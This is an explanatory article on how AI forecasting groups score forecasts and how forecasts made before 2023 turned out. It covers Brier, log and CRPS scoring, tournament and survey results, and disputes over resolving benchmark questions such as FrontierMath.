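# How AI forecasting organizations changed their methods after underestimating AI progress

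## Who forecasts AI progress and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating, usually in numbers, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Many forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare systems. Others concern milestones, such as the first AI that could replace a software engineer. Around 2022, AI systems reached certain benchmark scores well before several prominent forecasts had predicted. The groups that make or contribute to these forecasts have since changed their methods, in some cases because of those underestimates and in others for different reasons.

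### The organizations

Two of the older groups collect other people's opinions. Metaculus, which began in 2015, runs a website where thousands of forecasters give probabilities for questions on subjects from scientific progress to geopolitics. It publishes the median of their forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, as the Community Prediction. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded in the mid-2010s, surveys AI researchers about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. Its best-known survey, from January 2024, covers 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers.

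Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters started mainly by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. It became known for winning the 2020 season of the CSET-Foretell tournament. Several members are superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was announced in December 2022, with the psychologist Philip Tetlock as chief scientist. It studies forecasting and assembles panels of subject experts and skilled forecasters who answer the same questions. FRI grew out of a tournament on threats to humanity that had over 200 participants.

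The AI Futures Project, the youngest of the groups, writes scenarios, which are detailed narratives of how events might unfold. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, founded the group to produce a sequel to his 2021 scenario. It also maintains a quantitative model of AI development, whose lead authors include Lifland, of Samotsvety.

Epoch AI and METR mainly measure. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the group to 2021, when volunteers began collecting data on machine learning models; it became an organization in 2022. Epoch AI keeps databases on computing power, chips and investment, and tests new models itself. Its emphasis seems to have shifted early on. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* introduced it as a group forecasting transformative AI, whereas it now calls itself a "data-first research nonprofit", though it still forecasts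 AI's economic impact. METR, which Beth Barnes founded in 2022, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits up to AI research without human help. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own.)

Other people turn these measurements into forecasts. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A time horizon describes an existing model, so to get a date from it, forecasters have to decide how fast the horizon will grow and what length would matter. The AI Futures Project did this for its scenario *AI 2027*, and AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, has separate segments on how to forecast that growth and on when time horizons become infinite. If such a forecast fails, the error may be in the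 measurement, the assumed growth rate, or the step from task length to real-world consequences.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can grade needs a question and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for determining the answer. For the question "What will be the best score on benchmark X at the end of next year?", the criteria must specify whether unreleased models count, whether a model may use tools or several attempts, and whether a company's self-reported score is acceptable. Each choice can change the answer by several points, so a forecaster who understands AI progress well may still score poorly because of one of them.

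The forecast also has a lead time, which is the time between making it and learning the outcome. For a yes-or-no (binary) question, the forecaster gives a single probability. For a quantity or a date, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible values. On Metaculus, this means drawing a curve over a range and, if the range is open-ended, stating how likely the answer is to fall below or above it.

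### Scoring rules

The usual grade for yes-or-no forecasts comes from weather prediction. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to one event, 30% to a second and 10% to a third, and the first two happen:

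- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49
- (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. The second forecast accounts for nine-tenths of the total. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Brier's original formula adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as high as those on the halved scale that Metaculus uses. Some sites, including Good Judgment Open, still use the original formula. A 0.30 there equals 0.15 on the halved scale, so it is a better result than a 0.20 on Metaculus.

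The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that simply awards the probability placed on whatever happened. Ask such a forecaster whether a fair die will land on six. Her honest answer, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays her to exaggerate. With the Brier score, if she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is

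(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and she can only make the first term vanish by setting p equal to q. The second term is out of her hands. On an event with a true probability of 50%, even a perfect forecaster expects 0.25. As Metaculus pointed out in defending its record on AI, an average of about 0.2 can therefore mean poor forecasting or hard questions.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In Metaculus' example, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if wrong. A forecaster who said 0% for something that then happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

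For quantities and dates, the log score depends only on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, so it gives no credit for placing the rest of the probability near the truth rather than far away. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) cite José Bernardo's view that only the probability close to the true value should count, and contrast it with the view of atmospheric scientists who wanted scores that reward near misses.

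The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards forecasts that put probability close to the outcome. For any threshold, such as a benchmark score of 60%, the forecast implies a probability that the result will be at or below it. That probability can be given a Brier score once the result is known, and the CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent form that is easier to work with, which is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws.

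If the result is 75%, a forecaster who predicted exactly 60% gets a CRPS of 15 points, the size of the error. One who spread her probability evenly from 50% to 70% was also off by 15 points on average, but CRPS reduces her penalty by about 3.3 points for the spread in her forecast, leaving 11.7. If the result were 60%, the first forecaster would score 0 and the second about 1.7. CRPS therefore scores point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale, in the units of the quantity being forecast.

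All of these scores combine calibration and sharpness. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. Her forecasts are sharper the closer they are to 0% or 100%. If 40% of all questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which questions will resolve yes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

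### Bias and noise

None of these scores shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecaster who expected 20 points too much progress can get the same score as one who expected 20 too little. The direction matters a lot for AI because the complaint about the forecasts that failed around 2022 was that they predicted too little progress. Signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, keeps the direction. In this invented example, two forecasters predict the best score on four benchmarks, and the errors are in percentage points.

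| Benchmark | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's error | Forecaster B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | +20 | 50 | −10 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | −20 | 58 | −12 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 | +15 | 42 | −8 |
| 4 | 80 | 65 | −15 | 70 | −10 |
| Average signed error | | | 0 | | −10 |
| Average size of error | | | 17.5 | | 10 |

Forecaster A is the worse forecaster, even though she has no bias. Her errors average out to zero, but each of her forecasts was off by 15 or 20 points. Forecaster B's forecasts are always too low. Mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, which for B is 100 + 2 = 102. Adding ten points to each of B's forecasts would have cut that to 2. No such shift would help A, because her bias is already zero.

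It is harder to know in advance that B's ten-point error reflects a consistent bias rather than bad luck. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, four out of four would share a direction one time in eight, and eight out of eight one time in 128. But errors may not be independent. A single strong new model can raise the scores on all four benchmarks in the same month, in which case four misses are little more evidence of bias than one.

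The sign is reversed for forecasts of dates, where a positive error means that progress was faster than predicted. For example, a forecast of 2030 for something that happens in 2026 has an error of plus four years. It is safer to state in words whether a forecast overestimated or underestimated progress.

### Baselines and lead time

A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with a baseline, such as the score of a mechanical forecast that requires no insight. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists members' Brier scores on Good Judgment Open, where lower is better, together with the median score on the same questions. One member, belikewater, has 0.208 against a median of 0.253, and another, Vidur Kapur, has 0.276 against 0.372. Kapur's score is worse, probably because he picked harder questions, but he beat the median by 26%, compared with 18% for belikewater.

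Forecasts can be compared with the median forecaster's or with a mechanical baseline, which takes less work to produce. The choice of mechanical baseline can determine whether forecasts look good. Metaculus compares its yes-or-no forecasts with a constant 50%, and its forecasts of quantities with a flat distribution over the permitted range. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information 
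* tried a rule based on how earlier questions in the same categories had resolved. On AI questions, that rule scored 0.248 (lower is better), hardly better than always saying 50%, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.210.

Forecasting no change in a benchmark score is an easy baseline to beat, because the best score seldom falls. Assuming that the recent trend will continue is a fairer test for anyone who claims insight into AI progress. Suppose the best score was 25% a year ago, is 40% today and reaches 60% a year from now. A forecaster who predicted 50% would be off by 10 points. She would beat the no-change forecast of 40%, which would be off by 20 points, but lose to the trend forecast of 55%, which would be off by 5.

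Comparing track records also requires similar lead times, because forecasts generally improve as the outcome gets closer. A group can improve its average score just by asking about nearer events. Metaculus averages each score over the period for which a question is open, which blends early forecasts with late ones. Across all its yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.127 on that average but a worse 0.160 a tenth of the way through the open period, according to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*.

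A question such as "Will an AI do X before 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve no only in 2030. If someone grades the resolved questions of this kind in 2026, all of them will have resolved yes, and the forecasters will look too cautious even if their probabilities were right. Metaculus guards against this by counting the remaining time in the average, at a score of zero, when a question resolves early. Forecasts of what an AI will score on a fixed date avoid the problem because high and low results become known at the same time.

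A forecasting group that finds it has been expecting too little progress can change its method, and its next scores may well improve. That could mean its forecasts are now more accurate in general, or only that they are accurate on the questions being scored. Forecasters who now do well on benchmark scores a year ahead may do badly on some other quantity, such as how much AI speeds up research, or on dates ten years off. They may also overcorrect and start expecting too much progress. The question about the changes since 2022 is which of these happened.

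## How forecasts made before 2023 turned out

Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from a few tournaments and surveys that began before 2023 and whose questions have started to resolve. But forecasters often expected too much progress on the many questions unrelated to benchmarks, which covered chip prices, the number of new research papers, and when a robot would fold laundry.

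### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons. FRI could not soon check forecasts for dates as distant as 2100, so on questions beyond 2030 it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

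By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and FRI published a report on the forecasts' accuracy, which it summarized in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems in mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

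| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark, the figure is best read as the chance a group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If forecasters had no bias, the real score would be above their median about half the time, so these figures should average around 50% over many questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close enough to 50% to count as a good forecast, but the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU isn't. The Olympiad medal is a single event, and even calibrated forecasters see some unlikely events happen, but this should be true of only about one in 43 events to which they give a 2.3% chance.

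These are only four outcomes, and all of them depended heavily on the same advance in large language models, the systems trained on text that underlie ChatGPT, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Also, only about 30 AI specialists answered the tournament's questions on AI risk, by Hadshar's count.

Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

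Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may reflect real insight into language models or a general tendency to expect a lot from the technology one works on, and a handful of outcomes is too few to distinguish these explanations.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. FRI found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, too small to distinguish from luck. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

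Individual participants failed to beat either of two naive baselines, a forecast of no change and a simple trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that they beat the trend extrapolation.

FRI attributes the baselines' success partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast presumably did badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose substantially, but did well enough on other questions to compensate. The result is a good reason to check any forecast against the recent trend, but it doesn't show that someone extrapolating the trend in 2022 would have predicted the scores on MATH or MMLU.

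FRI had also wanted to know whether accuracy on near-term questions shows whose long-range views deserve more trust. So far it doesn't, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A larger set of AI questions comes from a Metaculus tournament with prize money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned the forecasts in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023) analyzes the accuracy and bias of forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions were about benchmark scores, computing power and its price, the number of new papers in various fields of AI, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

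Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from the middle. For each question, Prieto found the true value's percentile in the forecast distribution, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the distribution. A statistical test over all 69 questions found no departure from that pattern.

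The questions looked unbiased together because errors in opposite directions canceled out. There were 32 benchmark questions, and on 15 of them progress went beyond the forecast's 75th percentile, where one would expect about eight. Of the 17 questions that counted papers, 15 came in below the median forecast. Forecasters also expected too much of computing power, and slightly too much of the economic indicators, though Prieto couldn't rule out chance for the economic ones. Some examples:

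| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on COCO (detecting objects in images), June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Best score on COCO, January 2022 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Best score on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), February 2023 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| New papers on natural language processing, January 2021 to January 2022 | 9,582 | 8,066 |
| Graphics chip performance per dollar, January 2022 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
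| Computation in the largest training run by February 2023 (petaFLOPS-days) | 57,278 | 31,713 |
| Alphabet's market value, February 2023 | $1.84 trillion | $1.05 trillion |

Many of the benchmark misses were small. The first COCO forecast was off by 1.3 points, which counts as a bad miss mainly because forecasters had put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6. Prieto attributes the miss to forecasters expecting roughly no change from the record at the time, which a paper beat about a month after the question closed. On a benchmark for labeling the regions of an image, forecasters similarly moved their predictions toward the existing record as months passed without a new result. The new result, when it arrived, was unsurprising given the trend of the previous several years.

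Closer attention to trends would have improved the forecasts on several benchmarks, but forecasters got the paper counts wrong by relying too much on a trend. They expected the number of papers to keep growing exponentially, and growth slowed. They also expected graphics chips to offer nearly three times the performance per dollar that buyers got. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven prices up.

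Progress on a benchmark could also stall. The best score on SQuAD 2.0 was the same in June 2021 and February 2023, at 90.94, probably because scores were already high and researchers had newer benchmarks to work on. A forecaster who correctly expects AI to keep improving can still overestimate progress on a particular benchmark.

This pattern may mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. Prieto raised this interpretation but doubted it, because some of the other quantities are weak measures of AI progress. The world ranking of supercomputers, for example, mostly lists machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

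The crowd did only somewhat better than a flat distribution over the permitted range, beating it on about 70% of questions. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 across all Metaculus questions about quantities. A flat distribution scores zero, and higher is better. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, as the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, had been more favorable, calling accuracy and calibration "decent" on the basis of 22 resolved questions of the same four kinds.

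Scores did not get worse with lead time, defined here as the time from a question's closing to its resolution. This is surprising, but the test was weak. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of one extra day ran from −0.002 to 0.002 in log score. Over a year, that is about 0.7 in either direction, as large as the crowd's average score, so the analysis could have missed a serious loss of accuracy. The resolved questions also had lead times of only about two years at most, so they aren't evidence of how well the same crowd would forecast AI a decade ahead.

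### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts "near chance"?

In March 2023, a critic pointed out that Metaculus's Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in the "artificial intelligence" category. Its score across the whole site was about 0.13. Since always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, the critic concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were close to random.

Metaculus replied that May in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. It first objected that the critic's figure covered only one of the several categories under which the site files AI questions. Metaculus pooled the categories and got 152 resolved questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about quantities. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 (lower is better).

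The second objection was that even a perfect forecaster could score 0.207 on hard questions, since the expected score is worse than that for any event with a true probability between roughly 30% and 70%. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right. It repeatedly drew random outcomes for the 64 questions and scored the crowd on them. The crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs.

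This shows only that the score is compatible with good calibration. Metaculus did not claim that the crowd was well calibrated.

Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, gives the crowd's AI forecasts a score of 0.210, which is what someone would get by assigning a 54.2% chance to everything that happened and 45.8% to everything that didn't. Grilo thought that replacing 50% with 54.2% or 45.8% would seldom change a decision, though the crowd could be much more informative than that on individual questions. For all subjects together, the equivalent figures were 64.4% and 35.6%.

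Metaculus had a stronger case for its forecasts of quantities. It rescaled every question's range to run from 0 to 1 and computed the CRPS, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat distribution, a gap very unlikely to be due to luck. But a flat distribution is an easy baseline, because whoever writes the question chooses the range, and if the range is wide, a forecaster can do better just by ruling out absurd values.

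Prieto's tournament analysis, published two months later, found that forecasts of quantities only "narrowly" beat chance. The two analyses covered different questions, but the choice of score also matters, since only CRPS gives credit for near misses. The crowd's forecasts were often close to the truth but much too confident. On the COCO question from June 2021, the crowd was 1.3 points off and its log score was −2.61, far below that of a flat distribution. Someone from Metaculus acknowledged in the comments on the organization's reply that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst AI questions.

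An earlier study, Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), found the same fault in 16 resolved questions about quantities. If the Metaculus crowd had been well calibrated, about eight of the answers would have fallen between its 25th and 75th percentiles, but only two did. Of the other 14, eight missed in the direction of faster progress or less safety and six in the opposite direction.

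Metaculus forecasters tended to expect too much progress on Dillon's yes-or-no questions. For the 41 questions on whether some development would occur by a given date, the crowd's median probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of a count that low would have been about 2.5%. Dillon called the evidence weak, because one slow or fast period in AI affects many questions at once. Still, the Metaculus record as of mid-2021 suggested, if anything, that the crowd overestimated AI progress rather than underestimated it.

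### Milestones predicted by AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, judged which of 32 of these tasks AI had publicly achieved. It counted ten, and estimated that the median forecasts had implied about nine by then.

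The Brier score was 0.21, which Rethink Priorities considered fairly good. Metaculus's crowd scored practically the same on its AI questions, and its critic took that kind of score as a sign of near-random guessing. Since 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace right. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31.

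The grading was rough in places. Rethink Priorities rounded probabilities down instead of fitting a curve, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. Some rulings were also debatable, and Rethink Priorities changed two after readers objected, one about the game StarCraft and one about explaining moves in a game, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Its 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15.

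As in the Metaculus tournament, the good total hid errors in both directions. Under this grading, the researchers had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance, and four of them happened:

- winning at poker
- answering factual questions
- sorting long lists
- grouping images of unfamiliar objects

The other four were beating the best humans at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. Rethink Priorities judged that AI had done none of these.

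The researchers had given another 20 tasks a chance of between 10% and 49%, and AI achieved six of them. These included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Five of the six involved language or code, and the other was generating video from a photograph. The researchers had been too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language.

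AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, and this time the errors on language were more obvious. In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper gave two examples of tasks that respondents had expected to be years away: writing an essay for a high school history class, and outperforming experts at answering open-ended factual questions whose answers are easy to look up. By their account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

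When AI became able to get high marks for a high school essay depends on who does the grading. In early 2023, Rethink Priorities ruled that it could not yet do so, partly because a history teacher had graded two of ChatGPT's essays as below average. Cotra and Piper judged that GPT-4, which came out that March, could. By either judgment, the forecasts of several years were far too long.

Two examples can't show how accurate the whole survey was, especially since people tend to notice the milestones that AI has already reached. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post, who had been independently grading the 2016 survey, pointed out a more serious problem with the 2022 survey. Respondents had put at least one milestone about five years away when AI had already reached it before they answered. This means that some researchers didn't know what existing systems could do, regardless of which milestones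 came early. The commenter suspected that the 2016 survey's good result had been luck.

### Which way the errors ran

By mid-2023, forecasters had consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks, with the largest errors involving language models. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reported the same pattern in a contest he had commissioned in 2021, where the true scores on MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. FRI's results added support in 2025, after other groups had already changed their methods.

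Forecasts had not underestimated AI progress in general. Those about paper counts, chip prices, robotics and game playing had mostly predicted too much progress, and those about economic indicators had shown no clear bias.

The Metaculus crowd had somewhat overestimated the computation used in the largest training run by early 2023. Both groups in FRI's tournament, however, forecast that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only around $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper called this a massive underestimate and predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. The disagreement was mostly about how fast spending would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91%.

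Simply expecting everything sooner was therefore not a good way to correct for the surprises of 2022. Rethink Priorities tested that correction on the 2016 survey. If the researchers surveyed had expected every milestone in two-thirds of the time, their Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29. Expecting everything to take 1.5 times as long would have worsened it less, to 0.26. Moving only the language and coding milestones earlier would have improved the score, but the researchers would have had to know in 2016 that AI progress was about to speed up in language.

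## Questions with short lead times that a benchmark settles

Researchers have long answered surveys about when AI will match humans at every task, but their forecasts may take decades to check. A question such as "What will the best score on this benchmark be on December 31?" resolves within about a year, so forecasters can learn whether they were too high or too low in time to adjust.

The Metaculus tournament and Steinhardt's contest both used such questions before the misses of 2022. An annual public survey built around them is newer. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the first survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people took part. A second survey covers 2026.

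Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that people were arguing at the end of 2024 about whether AI progress had hit a wall. They wanted the survey to track the most important signs of progress and show which groups of forecasters predicted them best, and did not present it as a correction for earlier underestimates. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, complained that few people say exactly how fast AI has progressed or whether anyone predicted it. When the AI Futures Project announced the second survey in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it said its staff had found it useful to record their forecasts in advance and compare them with events.

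### The date of "weakly general" AI

A well-known example of the older kind of question is Metaculus's "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" (Anthony, 2020), which has drawn about 1,700 forecasters. It opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200, unless a system qualifies first.

To qualify as weakly general AI, a single system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full criteria.

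The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell programs from people. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to make the system fail. The criterion gives no pass rate for "reliably" and leaves the length of the conversation to the contest's rules. Metaculus's separate question about "general" rather than "weakly general" AI is more exact on this point. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market copy of that question, the test must last two hours and allow images and audio as well as text.

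The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each problem contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the system has to work out what "it" refers to. This criterion is the closest to a modern benchmark question because it has a named type of test and a threshold, though any "comparable data set" would count.

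The system must also reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working only from images of the exam pages. In 2016, that percentile was a score of 600. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is very hard to check because companies train their models on huge amounts of web text and rarely publish it.

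Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. The game was a popular test for programs that learn by trial and error. Companies that build language models have little reason to run this test, so a system might be able to pass long before anyone shows that it can.

The criteria also require a single system, not a collection of separate programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it sees in the Atari game. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as met, all but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are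 three different models, so his count doesn't show that any one system had met all three criteria.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. Two forecasters could agree about what AI will be able to do and still give dates years apart, because one expects a lenient panel or doubts that anyone will bother with the Atari game.

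### The best FrontierMath score in 2025

One question in the 2025 survey was what the best performance on FrontierMath would be by December 31, 2025. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gives the rules, which are much longer than the question.

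The rules allow tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code, keep notes or combine several attempts, but the AI may not have a systematic unfair advantage over the humans it is compared with. This excludes PASS@k, in which a model submits k answers and an automatic grader picks the best, because mathematicians normally have to commit to one answer. The survey's question on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, does allow PASS@k. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* explains that the humans who attempted RE-Bench could also see their scores as they worked.

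The AI also may not use more computing power than the wages of a human doing the same work equally well would buy. The best score was 2% when respondents made their forecasts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. The rule was already hard to apply, because OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent to get that score. A Manifold trader asked Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey, how much of the score would count.

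Lifland estimated the cost per problem for the AI and for humans at two levels of performance and drew a line between them on a logarithmic scale:

| | Cost per problem at 8% | Cost per problem at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | $200 | $1,000 |
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 |

On the first estimate, o3 became more expensive than humans at a score of about 16%, so only 16% would have counted. Lifland then decided that an Epoch AI employee's remark about cost had probably referred to the total cost rather than the cost per problem. The revised estimate put the score at which o3 became more expensive at about 24%. The survey adopted 24% as its new starting value and marked it as unconfirmed.

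Traders also disagreed about whose scores should count. One trader on Manifold's replacement for the original market said that OpenAI had reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, using the company's own scaffolding, while Epoch AI's test of the model had produced less than half that. The trader argued that scores obtained under different conditions aren't comparable and that companies have strong incentives to inflate them. Another replied that scaffolding is part of the AI system, and that the system is what matters in practice.

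AI Digest eventually resolved the question at 40.7%, a score from Epoch AI's testing. The starting value of 24% came from OpenAI's testing, whereas Epoch AI never measured more than 18.7% for o3. The best score rose by 22 points in 2025 by Epoch AI's measurements alone, while the survey's figures imply a rise of 17 points.

The 2026 survey has a similar question about Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* includes rules for several situations that the 2025 version left open. If Epoch AI releases an updated set of comparable difficulty, the new set counts. If a model comes out in 2026 but nobody tests it until the following January, Lifland may include it. Lifland has the final say on all rulings.

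Scaffolding can matter even more than it did for o3-mini. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games using ARC Prize's standard software. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. A question about the best score on this benchmark that didn't specify the software would have two defensible answers, 37 points apart.

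### How benchmark questions go wrong

The starting value can be out of date. The 2025 survey also asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI revenue in that total was from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so the old figure may explain around 40% of the error, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

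The survey had the same problem with Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks. Respondents read that the best score was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Binksmith and colleagues acknowledged that the organizers hadn't known about the higher score.

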